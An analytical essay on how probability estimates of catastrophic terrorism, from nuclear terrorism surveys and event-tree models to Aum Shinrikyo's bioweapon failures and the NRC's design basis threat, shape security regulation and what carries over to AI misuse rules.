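# How threat estimates for catastrophic misuse shape security regulation of AI

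## What a threat estimate is and how it becomes a rule

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass deaths or very large damage. Fear of it has shaped controls on nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and encryption, and since about 2023 governments and AI companies have restricted AI models partly for the same reason. These controls mostly target non-state actors, meaning people or groups who do not act for a government, such as terrorist organisations, criminal gangs or lone attackers. Each study and law sets its own threshold for when misuse becomes catastrophic, so two figures for "the risk" may describe quite different events.

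A threat estimate is a judgement, in words or numbers, of how likely and how feasible an attack is. Officials rely on these estimates for catastrophic attacks because there is little or no data on past ones, whereas regulators of cars or ladders can look up how many people were hurt last year.

### Threat and risk

Security analysts usually reserve "threat" for the attacker, and break it into intent (does anyone want to do this?) and capability (could they?). Risk takes in the consequences as well. The standard formula is

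risk = probability × harm

so an attack with a 1% chance each year of killing 10,000 people carries the same risk as one with a 10% chance of killing 1,000: an expected 100 deaths a year. Many analysts add a third factor, the vulnerability of the target. Researchers at the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, point out that statisticians use the word in yet another way. In decision theory a risk belongs to an action, and it is the average loss to expect if one takes that action. This is probably the most useful sense for a regulator, who has to compare the expected loss with a rule and without it.

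Assessments go wrong when they blur these distinctions. An unguarded stadium is vulnerable whether or not anyone wants to attack it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, criticised a US government assessment of bioterrorism for focusing on vulnerabilities and severe scenarios and giving little weight to what was known about adversaries' intent and capability. As a result, the group argued, the assessment gave no basis for judging how worried to be about bioterrorism compared with other dangers.

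A threat estimate for a new technology should also distinguish baseline risk, which would exist without the technology, from marginal risk, which the technology adds. If attackers can already do most of what a new tool allows, its marginal risk is small, even if the attack would be terrible.

### Four ways to make an estimate

**Counting past events** is how motor insurers estimate risk. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) notes that young men in Britain pay higher premiums because a long record of accidents shows that they crash more often. The method needs many events of the same kind, and there have been too few similar cases of catastrophic misuse to use it.

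Decades without an attack are only weak evidence that the probability of one is low. Suppose that no attack of some kind has happened in 50 years, that the annual probability p has stayed constant, and that the years are independent. The chance of 50 years without an attack is then (1 − p)^50, which equals 5% when p is 5.8%. At 95% confidence, the record is therefore compatible with an annual probability of up to about 6%. (Dividing three by the number of years gives approximately the same limit.) Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 years without an attack. The record also does little to distinguish between smaller probabilities. Fifty years without an attack would occur 61% of the time if the annual probability were 1%, and 99.5% of the time if it were one in 10,000, so the record favours the lower figure by less than two to one.

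The 6% is a ceiling, not a best guess. *Rare Events* (2009), a study of catastrophic terrorism written for the Department of Defense by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, includes an old formula for a best guess in an appendix. If someone who knew nothing about an urn's contents has drawn N balls from it, all white, they should put the chance that the next is white at (N + 1)/(N + 2). Fifty years without an attack therefore give a 51/52 chance of another, which leaves about a 2% chance of an attack next year. Much of that 2% comes from assuming total prior ignorance, and hardly anyone who studies terrorism is that ignorant about it.

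JASON also tried to get around the shortage of data by extrapolating from small attacks to large ones, as seismologists do with earthquakes. It used a published curve fitted to 9,101 fatal terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2006. On this curve, the chance that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to x^−1.38, so attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 24 times rarer. With about 2,400 fatal attacks expected per decade, the curve implied about a 7% chance that another attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 in New York would happen somewhere in the world within ten years.

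JASON then criticized its own estimate, which assumes that the rate of attacks stays constant and that large attacks come from the same distribution as small ones. Attacks with a weapon terrorists have never used, such as a nuclear bomb, may follow a different distribution that data on car bombs cannot reveal. JASON concluded that nobody can validate a model that predicts events that have never occurred, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model. It also rejected the suggestion that urgency justified suspending the usual scientific standards.

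**Multiplying the steps of an attack** replaces one unanswerable question with several smaller ones. The analyst lists what an attacker must do (acquire a material, build a device, move it, use it), estimates the probability of each step given success so far, and multiplies these probabilities. Engineers developed these "event trees" to study failures in nuclear reactors and other large systems. The result is very sensitive to the estimate for each step. Five steps give a 17% chance of success if each is put at 70%, but only 0.2% if each is put at 30%. With ten steps, the two results differ by a factor of nearly 5,000. Analysts who treat the steps as independent also tend to underestimate the overall probability, because a group that can manage the early steps is more likely than average to manage the later ones.

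Downes and Hobbs have a deeper objection. A valve does not change its failure rate because an engineer has studied it, whereas attackers choose their route in the light of the defences. To put a probability on a group's attempt to buy material on the black market, the analyst must already understand the group's whole strategy, which is what the model was meant to reveal. The trees are still useful for showing where two analysts part company. As sources of a final number they have done badly. Downes and Hobbs found published annual probabilities of nuclear terrorism ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two, a gap of nine orders of magnitude. (The higher figure was really a ten-year estimate. Converted to a yearly rate it comes to about 7%, which narrows the gap to eight.)

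**Asking experts** is the remaining option when there are no past events to count, and it usually supplies the inputs to an event tree as well. The formal version, expert elicitation, is a structured survey that asks specialists for probabilities. Some surveys also include superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. These probabilities express degrees of belief, so two competent people can hold different ones without either breaking the laws of probability. Experts do best when they can calibrate themselves against similar events whose frequency they know, and Downes and Hobbs argue that no such events exist for nuclear terrorism. In their view, more expertise cannot close that gap because nobody has the missing knowledge. The Combating Terrorism Center's researchers are more hopeful. They would openly treat an analyst's best guess as a starting belief,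 called a "prior" in Bayesian statistics, and revise it by rule as evidence arrives. That makes the guess easier to inspect, but while evidence is scarce the estimate will stay close to the analyst's first guess.

**Testing what people can do** is the only one of the four methods that generates new data. Researchers give volunteers a task that simulates part of an attack, let some of them use the technology in question, and compare their results with those of a control group. For AI models, the measured improvement is called uplift. These trials measure only capability. They can't show how many people would attempt an attack unprompted, because the researchers asked the volunteers to try. They also never test a whole attack, because that would be unsafe.

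Exercises that test the defenders have a similar limit. JASON reviewed a planned game in which officials from several agencies would spend two hours a day for a month looking for terrorist plots hidden in streams of ordinary data. The game would include at least three plots, and the players knew there was something to find, whereas on almost any real day there is nothing. JASON wanted the game run many times, with plots inserted only sparingly, so that it would also measure false alarms.

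### Four jobs in regulation

A threat estimate can shape a rule in several ways. It can justify the rule by showing that the danger is great enough to warrant the cost of the safeguard. It can set the rule's scope, meaning which materials, organisms or machines the rule covers. Recent AI laws, for example, use compute thresholds, which impose duties on developers who train a model with more than a given amount of computation. An estimate can also act as a trigger, as when an AI company promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches some level of ability, or once the company can no longer rule that level out. Finally, it can specify the attacker to be stopped, as in nuclear regulation, where a "design basis threat" describes the attacker a plant must be able to defeat.

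A guard force needs to know how many attackers to expect and how they will be armed, but it can train without knowing how likely an attack is. A cost-benefit analysis depends most on that likelihood. A threat estimate may therefore be good enough to specify an attacker but nearly worthless for justifying the expense of defending against one.

Where the likelihood is unknown, an analyst can turn the question round and ask how high it would have to be for the safeguard to pay for itself. This is break-even analysis. Let the safeguard cost C a year, let the attack do harm L, and let the safeguard remove a fraction r of the probability p. The expected benefit is p × r × L, which equals the cost when

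p = C / (r × L)

In an invented case, a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would stop 40% of attacks. An attack would kill 5,000 people, and the regulator values each life at $10 million, so L is $50 billion. The break-even probability is $100 million divided by $20 billion (40% of L), which is 0.5% a year, or one attack in 200 years. On grounds of cost alone, anyone who thinks an attack is likelier than that should favour the safeguard, and others should oppose it.

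The threshold depends a lot on the inputs. If the attack would kill 500 people, it rises to 5% a year; if it would kill 50,000, it falls to 0.05%. A safeguard that stops only a tenth of attacks needs a probability of 2%. A rule about AI models can remove only the marginal risk, which is the part of the probability that the models add. If they account for a tenth of the total, the total has to reach 5% before the original safeguard breaks even. As the earlier calculation showed, 50 years without an attack cannot exclude any of these figures. The method gives the probability at which a safeguard breaks even, but people still have to judge whether the actual probability is that high.

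*Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) applied the method to a proposal to tighten document checks at US land borders, because the data and methods for estimating the benefits directly were inadequate. The journal version, *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit‐Cost Analysis* (Willis and LaTourrette, 2008), took the expected yearly loss from terrorism from a commercial insurance model and solved for r instead. This is the "critical risk reduction", the share of the loss that the rule must prevent to cover its cost. Officials then have to judge how effective the rule would be rather than how likely an attack is, which they may find easier, but the result depends on the insurance model's estimate of the loss.

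Such care seems to have been unusual. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* quotes a 2010 finding by a committee of the National Research Council, through which the US national academies advise government. The committee found no risk analysis methods at the Department of Homeland Security that were yet adequate to support the department's decisions.

### Seeing too much and seeing too little

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. It is hard to prove for rare attacks because the evidence is consistent with a wide range of probabilities. Fifty years without an attack, for example, would not rule out an annual probability of 4%. Critics therefore tend to challenge the reasoning behind an estimate. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* reviews the more than $1 trillion that the United States added to its domestic security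 spending in the decade after 2001. It accuses officials of focusing on worst cases, adding probabilities that they should have multiplied, ranking dangers against each other without assessing how large any of them was, and exaggerating what terrorists could do. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes the scenarios in two well-known exercises on biological attack as ranging from very highly exaggerated to "hysterical".

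The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the related idea of securitisation in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. An issue becomes securitised when someone with standing presents it as an existential threat, the audience accepts this, and the issue moves out of ordinary politics, so that emergency measures seem legitimate. The theory does not depend on whether the threat is real. A government can securitise a danger while describing it accurately, and an ordinary budget committee can accept an inflated estimate without any talk of emergency. Securitisation and inflated estimates often occur together because people are less likely to question a threat's probability when they are told that survival is at stake. A 0.5% chance of extinction and a 0.005% chance can sound much alike, though in a break-even calculation the first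 justifies a hundred times as much spending.

The opposite error has an equally long history. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of why the United States failed to foresee the attack of December 1941 even though it could read Japan's top-secret codes. In a passage reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Schelling wrote that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility that nobody has examined looks strange and therefore unlikely, so it stays unexamined. Schelling also warned against "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". That warning matters when people cite him in support of a particular alarm, because attention to one vivid scenario can hide another.

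In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) try to turn this worry into a procedure for AI. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet, and they argue that estimates built on past events alone leave out the last two. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters put probabilities and losses on them, repeatedly. US terrorism insurance offers a partial precedent. In its 2024 data request, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters kept independent of each other, with good reason, because each added detail makes a story more convincing even though it can only lower the story's probability.

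Psychologists call that error the conjunction fallacy. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz examined it, along with other biases, in a 2011 article on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism. He divided the experts into optimists, pessimists and pragmatists, who drew on the same small body of evidence but reached very different conclusions. He attributes part of the disagreement to mental shortcuts, some of which lead to underestimates and some to overestimates, while others mainly damage the debate. Judging likelihood by how easily an example comes to mind can lead to either error. An attack that has never happened seems unlikely because it is hard to picture, but a recent disaster or a good thriller can make it easier to picture and so seem more likely. Overconfidence affects all three groups. Koblentz argues that experts share these habits with the public, so surveying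 specialists does not remove them. That doesn't mean the specialists are wrong, or wrong in any particular direction.

### Why forecasts of attacks are hard to score

Such disputes are hard to settle by waiting to see what happens. Weather forecasts can be checked this way because there are many of them, and about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain should be wet. There are few comparable forecasts of a catastrophe, and people who take one seriously try to prevent the catastrophe.

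Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of an attack at 5% a year, the government responds with a safeguard that halves it, and ten years pass without an attack. The forecaster credits the safeguard. A sceptic replies that the probability was 0.5% all along and that the safeguard did nothing. Ten years without an attack had a 78% chance of happening if the forecaster is right and a 95% chance if the sceptic is right. That outcome is only about 1.2 times as likely on the sceptic's account, so it is weak evidence for the sceptic. Reassuring forecasts have the opposite problem, because officials who relax their guard in response may bring on the attack that was forecast to be unlikely.

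Attackers also adapt to defences. Downes and Hobbs cite research finding that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but hostage-taking and assassination attempts rose, and about as many people died as before. A forecast of hijackings would therefore have been much less accurate than a forecast of deaths. JASON used a simple game to show why a competent defence makes forecasts of specific attacks unreliable. The defender does best by spending a fixed budget on the most attractive targets until several look equally attractive to the attacker, and can then no longer predict which one the attacker will choose.

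A forecaster can reduce the difficulty by giving two estimates, one for a world with the rule and one for a world without it, although only one of them can ever be checked. JASON advised testing smaller claims, such as whether payments to the families of people who renounce terrorism lower the rate at which released prisoners return to it. That question can be answered within a few years. The group also wanted forecasters to report their false alarms, which the literature on terrorism had largely neglected in favour of predictions that came true. It used earthquake prediction in China to show why. The Chinese authorities correctly predicted a large earthquake at Haicheng in the 1970s, but in the late 1990s the country had more than thirty widely publicised earthquake warnings, with evacuations and closed businesses, and none proved accurate. The government then introduced penalties for false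 warnings.

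## Nuclear terrorism and the security of nuclear plants

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb. To do so, a group would have to steal or buy a finished weapon, or build one from fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium). Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get such material and failed. After September 2001, many specialists in the United States feared that a terrorist group would set off a nuclear bomb, and several of them estimated the probability. The same fear contributed to the case for invading Iraq in 2003. An attack on a nuclear power plant is a different danger, because it could release radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The US regulator addresses that danger with a rule that does not depend on an estimate of how likely an attack is.

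### The estimates and their time spans

In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years "more likely than not". Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, lists this among several figures that rest on personal judgement rather than formal analysis. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, gave even odds for the same decade. The physicist Richard Garwin told Congress in 2007 that a US or European city faced a 10–20% chance of such an attack each year, which comes to 65–89% over a decade. The nuclear analyst David Albright put the ten-year chance below 1%.

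Matthew Bunn (2006), a nuclear security specialist, replaced the overall judgement with a model that gave a probability to each stage from a group's first attempt to acquire a weapon or material through to the detonation. BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*, a commentary from a nuclear policy think tank, lists some of the inputs, including two plausible nuclear terrorist groups, each with a 30% chance per year of making an attempt. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) reported the result as a 29% chance of an attack in the next decade, or just over 3% a year. The two groups would make 0.6 attempts a year on average, so roughly one attempt in 18 would have to end in an explosion to produce that result. Bunn offered the inputs as one plausible set and called the uncertainties very large.

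John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, also broke the attack into steps, but he estimated a far lower chance of success. His 2008 paper *The Atomic Terrorist* lists 20 obstacles that a group must overcome in sequence. A group with a 50% chance of overcoming each obstacle would succeed less than once in a million attempts. Mueller thought a one-in-three chance at each was more realistic, which reduces the odds of success to about one in 3.5 billion.

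Allison's figure and Mueller's lower one are the two ends of the range of nine orders of magnitude that Downes and Hobbs reported. Neither is really annual. Mueller's covers a single attempt, so converting it to an annual figure requires a number of attempts per year. At Bunn's rate of 0.6 attempts a year, it becomes about one in six billion annually. More than three of the nine orders of magnitude come from Mueller's choice between a half and a third as the odds at each obstacle, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could settle that choice.

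The most quoted figures come from *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). Senator Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, approached 132 specialists, and 85 responded. They estimated the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world, including attacks by governments. The median estimate was 10% over the next five years and 20% over the next ten, and the averages were 16.4% and 29.2%. In response to a separate question, 79% chose terrorists as the more likely culprit.

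The survey's ten-year average is similar to Bunn's 29% but does not confirm it, because the two numbers describe different events and the median answer was much lower. The survey was also not independent of the other estimates, since Allison was one of the 85 respondents.

The table converts the ten-year figures to yearly ones on the assumption that the probability stays constant.

| Estimate | Event | Figure as given | Yearly equivalent |
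|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2004 | Terrorist nuclear attack on America | More than 50% in ten years | More than 6.7% |
| Perry, 2004 | Terrorist nuclear attack | 50% in ten years | 6.7% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack by anyone | Median 20% in ten years | 2.2% |
| Albright, 2005 | Terrorist nuclear attack | Less than 1% in ten years | Less than 0.1% |
| Bunn, 2006 | Terrorist nuclear attack | 29% in ten years | 3.4% |
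| Garwin, 2007 | Attack on a US or European city | 10–20% a year | 10–20% |
| Mueller, 2008 | Success of one terrorist attempt | Less than one in a million, or about one in 3.5 billion | Depends on the number of attempts |

### Why a long chain gives a tiny number

Mueller's result depends more on the length of his list than on any pessimism about terrorists' skill. A group with an 80% chance of overcoming each of 20 obstacles would succeed only 1.2% of the time. The length of the list is also partly the analyst's choice. Splitting one even-odds obstacle into two, each with even odds, halves the final estimate without changing the attacker's task.

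Treating the steps as independent also makes the estimate too low, sometimes by a very large factor. Suppose that one group in a hundred is very capable and has a 90% chance at every obstacle, while the other 99 each have slightly less than a 50% chance, so that the average chance of passing the first obstacle is 50%. A capable group gets through all 20 obstacles with a probability of 0.9^20, or 12%, so a group picked at random succeeds about once in 800 attempts. Mueller's method, which would apply the 50% average at every obstacle, gives one in a million. The results differ because almost any group that reaches the fifteenth obstacle is one of the capable ones, and its chance of passing is therefore close to 90%.

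Allowing repeated tries changes the estimate even more. If a group can make three independent tries at each obstacle, a 50% chance of passing each one becomes 87.5%, and the chance of passing all 20 rises from one in a million to about 7%. Only some obstacles allow this. A workshop that ruins a component can make another, but a buyer whose black-market contact turns out to be a police officer will not get another try. A sceptic can fairly reply that a plot has to stay secret throughout, and each extra try is another chance to get caught.

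Repeating the whole plot helps the attacker little until q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, reaches roughly one in a thousand. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a thousand attempts, that is only 0.1% if q is one in a million, but about 70% if q is one in 800.

These corrections all raise Mueller's estimate, but they do not show that Bunn's is right. Downes and Hobbs point out that Bunn based his 20% chance of success in a black-market purchase on two cases, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, and that both groups had failed. Bunn acknowledged that this evidence was thin.

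### What went wrong with the survey

Lugar said that his survey was not a scientific poll. Nearly two decades later, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reviewed it question by question in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, written for the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. They found that the questions were too broad and left important terms undefined, including "nuclear explosion" and "terrorist". Some questions forced a choice that a specialist might well reject. Respondents had to say whether terrorists were more likely to acquire a working weapon or to make one, and whether a government or terrorists would be behind an attack, with no option for both acting together.

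The survey also asked for a single number, without a range or reasons. So when the answers on a nuclear attack within ten years ranged from 0% to 100%, nobody could tell whether the respondents disagreed about the security of Russian stockpiles, al-Qaeda's engineers or what the question meant. Thirteen of the 79 people who answered chose a figure between 50% and 59%, while the bands on either side got one answer each. Many of the thirteen probably wrote 50% because they had no idea. Four others said 100%, which accounts for five percentage points of the 29.2% average.

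Asking for percentages may also have pushed the answers up. Booker and colleagues note that a percentage scale does not suit people who think in orders of magnitude, and that the published charts group all answers above zero and below 10% in one band. Mueller's and Albright's estimates would both have fallen in that band.

Hardly any respondents were experts on everything the 21 questions covered, yet most answered most of the questions. The reviewers blame the organisers for this, and to some extent the respondents, who could have declined. They are more critical of the people who later used the survey. Of the 119 documents they found that cited it, 105 did not explicitly criticise its methods. Of the 94 that quoted its numbers, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. The reviewers found little direct evidence that the survey had changed minds or shaped policy.

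In a prominent claim, Lugar put the combined chance of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. The reviewers could not find a combination of the averages or medians that produced these figures. They may well come from compounding the four medians as if the risks were independent, which gives 48% and 67%. The same passage of the survey that gives the combined figures warns that the risks are not independent.

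Michael Krepon, one of the 85, remarked in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009) that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to prove accurate. He borrowed an explanation from the political scientist Richard Betts, that the people who study such questions are those inclined to worry about them. That is a plausible source of bias, but the years without a nuclear attack are weak evidence of it, because even if the chance of an attack within five years really was 10%, five years without one was the likely outcome.

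Booker and colleagues also call the forecasts poor, but this part of their review is less convincing. Part of the analysis counts only the respondents who answered 0% as correct, so a forecaster who said 5% would count as wrong. Another calculation, which they offer only as an illustration, better shows how much the years without attacks should change the estimate. It treats the survey answers as a starting belief and updates on the absence of attacks, which lowers the ten-year average only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

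### Whether any number means anything

Downes and Hobbs conclude that nobody can give a meaningful probability of nuclear terrorism. They use the geographer John Adams's classification of risks. People perceive some risks directly, like a hot stove, and others only through science, like cholera in drinking water. For the rest, which Adams calls "virtual" risks, the data are too poor to constrain estimates, and reputable analysts contradict each other. Downes and Hobbs put nuclear terrorism in this category, for which their typical example is an invasion by hostile aliens.

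This argument goes a little too far, because the record does count against the highest estimates. If Garwin's range had held since 2007, the chance of reaching 2026 without an attack would have been about 14% at the lower end and 1.4% at the upper end. New security measures may have reduced the risk since 2007, so Garwin could still have been right at the time. The argument is much stronger for the lowest estimates, since years without an attack barely help to distinguish one small probability from another.

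Defenders of the models reply that the final number is the least useful part. Bunn invited readers who disliked his inputs to substitute their own, which lets them trace a disagreement to a particular step. Downes and Hobbs accept this use. They want groups of experts to work through a shared model and treat each disagreement as a topic for research, and they want models in which attackers respond to new defences. They also warn that a model's structure can hide something important, since a chain of steps in a fixed order leaves little room for a group that changes its plan halfway.

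A second reply is that precision is unnecessary because the harm would be so large. Bunn argues that even a risk dramatically smaller than his own figure would justify a broad range of countermeasures. The Belfer Center's *U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism* likewise holds that a small probability is enough to justify urgent action. A break-even calculation shows how small that probability can be. Bunn's expected loss of $1.17 trillion over the decade implies harm of roughly $4 trillion per attack. At that level of harm, a hypothetical programme that costs $1 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk would pay for itself if the annual probability of an attack were at least 0.25%. Bunn's estimate is more than ten times that threshold, and the survey's median is also well above it. Albright's estimate is below it, and Mueller's is thousands of times too low even on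 his more generous assumption. The argument therefore works against someone who thinks Bunn's estimate is a few times too high, but not against someone who accepts Mueller's arithmetic without the corrections to it.

### A rule that describes the attacker

In the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, wrote a design basis threat for deliberate attacks instead of relying on probabilities. It had good reason to use probabilities, because it had worked with them in studying reactor accidents. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) recounts how event trees took shape in the reactor safety studies of the 1970s, the best-known of which the commission published in 1975.

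The document specifies how many attackers a plant must be able to defeat, how well trained they are, and which weapons and tactics they can use. It also allows for help from an insider. The details are secret because a real attacker could use them to work out how large a force to bring. Each plant's owner writes a security plan to meet these specifications, hires and arms a private guard force, and submits the plan to the commission for approval. The commission's inspectors then stage mock attacks to test whether the guards can cope. No step in this process requires an estimate of how likely an attack is.

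Officials still need evidence to write the description, but this evidence is easier to get. According to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, the commission's threat staff studied intelligence on what terrorists around the world had shown they could do. They used a standard screening tool to decide which capabilities to include. The number of attackers came partly from the size of known terrorist cells and partly from a judgement that several cells, like those of September 2001, would not all attack the same plant.

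The commission does not claim that this is the worst attack possible. A rule from 1967 excuses plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". Officials originally had in mind a Cuban strike on a reactor in Florida. In 2003 the commission did not use that rule to exclude groups such as al-Qaeda, but it said that no private guard force could reasonably defend against every threat, and gave attacks from the air as an example.

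By 2006 the commission had revised the description twice. The first revision added a vehicle bomb, after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and an incident that year in which a driver forced entry to a nuclear site. The second, made in April 2003 in response to the September 2001 attacks, added more attackers, more kinds of weapons and a bigger vehicle bomb. Plants had until October 2004 to put their new plans into effect. The industry's trade body estimated that all security improvements at 65 sites since the attacks had cost more than $1.2 billion. The rule was not based on any estimate of how likely an attack was, so nobody can use it to judge whether that money was well spent.

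In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress ordered the commission to rewrite the rule and consider 12 factors. These included large explosives, modern weapons and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of a plant (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The changes that the Congressional Research Service (2006) describes covered attackers who worked in several teams, entered from several points and were willing to die. They also covered attackers who arrived by water or combined a vehicle bomb with a separate assault. The rules on insiders also became more flexible.

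### How the industry got a say

GAO called the process behind the 2003 revision generally logical and well defined. It found that the number of attackers broadly matched what the threat staff had recommended, but the list of weapons did not. The staff had shown a draft to the nuclear industry, which objected that some of the weapons would be prohibitively expensive to defend against, or would be used only by a hostile state and so were the government's responsibility. After meetings with the industry, the staff dropped certain weapons from their recommendations. The commissioners then removed two more that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use against a plant.

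Commission officials told the auditors that the staff's changes resulted from further study of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. The auditors did not say this was untrue, but they concluded that the process "created the appearance" of changes made to suit the industry. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that had criticised plant security for years, went further. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, she told Congress that the report detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence". The auditors' wording seems safer on the published evidence. The sequence of events is suspicious, but threat intelligence leaves so much to judgement that the staff could have changed their minds honestly.

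The auditors' second criticism matters more for anyone who wants to copy the system. They accepted that the commissioners could consider what it was reasonable to ask of a private guard force. But the commissioners had written down no criteria for "reasonable", such as a limit on cost, and officials said that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. Cost had therefore influenced a rule meant to describe a threat, and nobody had openly weighed it against the danger. Regulators can set a design basis threat without estimating how likely an attack is, but they still have to decide how much protection is enough, and here the commissioners did so while editing a secret list of weapons.

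The commission later changed its procedure so that the threat staff no longer collected the industry's views while forming their own, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. The commissioners can still side with the industry, but they now have an assessment finished before the industry commented on it.

The mock attacks had weaknesses too. By November 2005 inspectors had tested 20 of the 65 sites under the new programme, and the auditors thought it too early to say that every plant could defeat the attackers in the description. At one exercise the auditors watched, the guards may have learned the scenario in advance because of a lapse in secrecy. Even so, a mock attack lets inspectors see whether a guard force wins, and no comparable test exists for a claim that the annual risk is 3%.

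### How far the nuclear case carries over to AI

Nuclear security has a great advantage because an attacker needs a rare material. Lugar described fissile material as virtually impossible for terrorists to create. The chance of a nuclear attack can therefore never be higher than the chance of getting the material or a finished weapon. If guards and inventories hold that chance to one in a thousand, even a brilliant bomb designer has at most a one in a thousand chance of carrying out an attack. This is why the advice drawn from Bunn's model, to secure the stockpiles first, was useful despite the doubts about the model's output.

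Misuse of AI often has no such ceiling. A cyberattack, for instance, needs no rare substance, and a model that is good at writing and planning can help at many stages at once. Small improvements then compound, so raising the chance of passing each of 20 obstacles from 50% to 55% makes overall success almost seven times as likely. If the same tool helps at every stage, a group that gets past the early stages with its help will probably get past the later ones too. An analyst who multiplies 20 separate averages would miss this correlation.

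Governments can restrict the advanced chips on which companies train large models, much as they control enriched uranium. But this restricts people who want to build a frontier model. Someone who wants to misuse a finished one needs only access to it or a copy of its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Developers of open-weight models publish this file, so nobody needs to steal it. When the weights are secret, a thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so a stocktake will not reveal the theft, and police cannot be sure of recovering every copy.

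The design basis threat carries over best to the theft of model weights. A company can specify a thief's skills and resources and hire testers to act as that thief, and some AI companies define security levels for their models in roughly this way. The concept fits the misuse of a public chatbot much less well, because the chatbot's owner gives millions of strangers access, rather than keeping them out as a plant's guards do, and has to work out which few of them mean harm. Testers can still act as attackers, but they have to cover every harmful request a customer might make, while a plant's guards have only one site to defend.

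The commission reviewed the terrorist threat every six months, but both of its revisions to the threat estimate up to 2003 followed real attacks, because its staff relied on what terrorists had already done. That was defensible while attackers' abilities changed slowly. But an AI model can change what an amateur can do within months of its release, so a regulator who waits for an attack before revising the estimate will base it on an older model's capabilities.

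## Bioterrorism after the Tokyo subway attack and the anthrax letters

A biological weapon spreads disease with a living organism, such as a bacterium or virus, or uses a poison that such an organism makes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent years trying to make one before it attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995 with sarin, a chemical nerve agent. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American senators and journalists. The two attacks killed 18 people. Many American officials took them as a sign that terrorists might soon kill thousands with disease. The United States tightened its controls on dangerous organisms, set aside $5.6 billion for medicines and vaccines, and planned to vaccinate up to 10 million health and emergency workers against smallpox. Officials did not publish a probability of attack to justify any of these measures.

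### What Aum Shinrikyo achieved

Aum had far more money and scientific training than most terrorist groups. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews that a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, held with the cult's leading members, some of them on death row. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and two dozen or so properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. Its followers had donated hundreds of millions of dollars. It worked on biological weapons intermittently from 1990 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

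The cult's biological work caused no known casualties. It tried to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, and later anthrax, and released what it had made in and around Tokyo. Danzig's team estimated that the cult produced 450 tonnes of liquid in the botulinum effort alone. The liquid did not harm test mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no sign of illness. Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium, and that if it had, other obstacles would very likely have stopped it. The police took samples in 1993 after neighbours complained of a foul smell, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

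Aum had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. It killed seven people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994. The subway attack the following year eventually killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Danzig attributed the difference to tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said in remarks reported in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), but biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". The head of Aum's biological programme had studied virology and had little experience with bacteria.

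Sceptics and pessimists both cite this case. Sceptics argue that if a group with Aum's money and scientists could not make an effective biological weapon, a typical terrorist cell has little chance. But Aum was badly run. Its members looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and Bleek blames its failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) raised the possibility that cults are bad at this kind of work, in which case a more sober group might get further with fewer resources.

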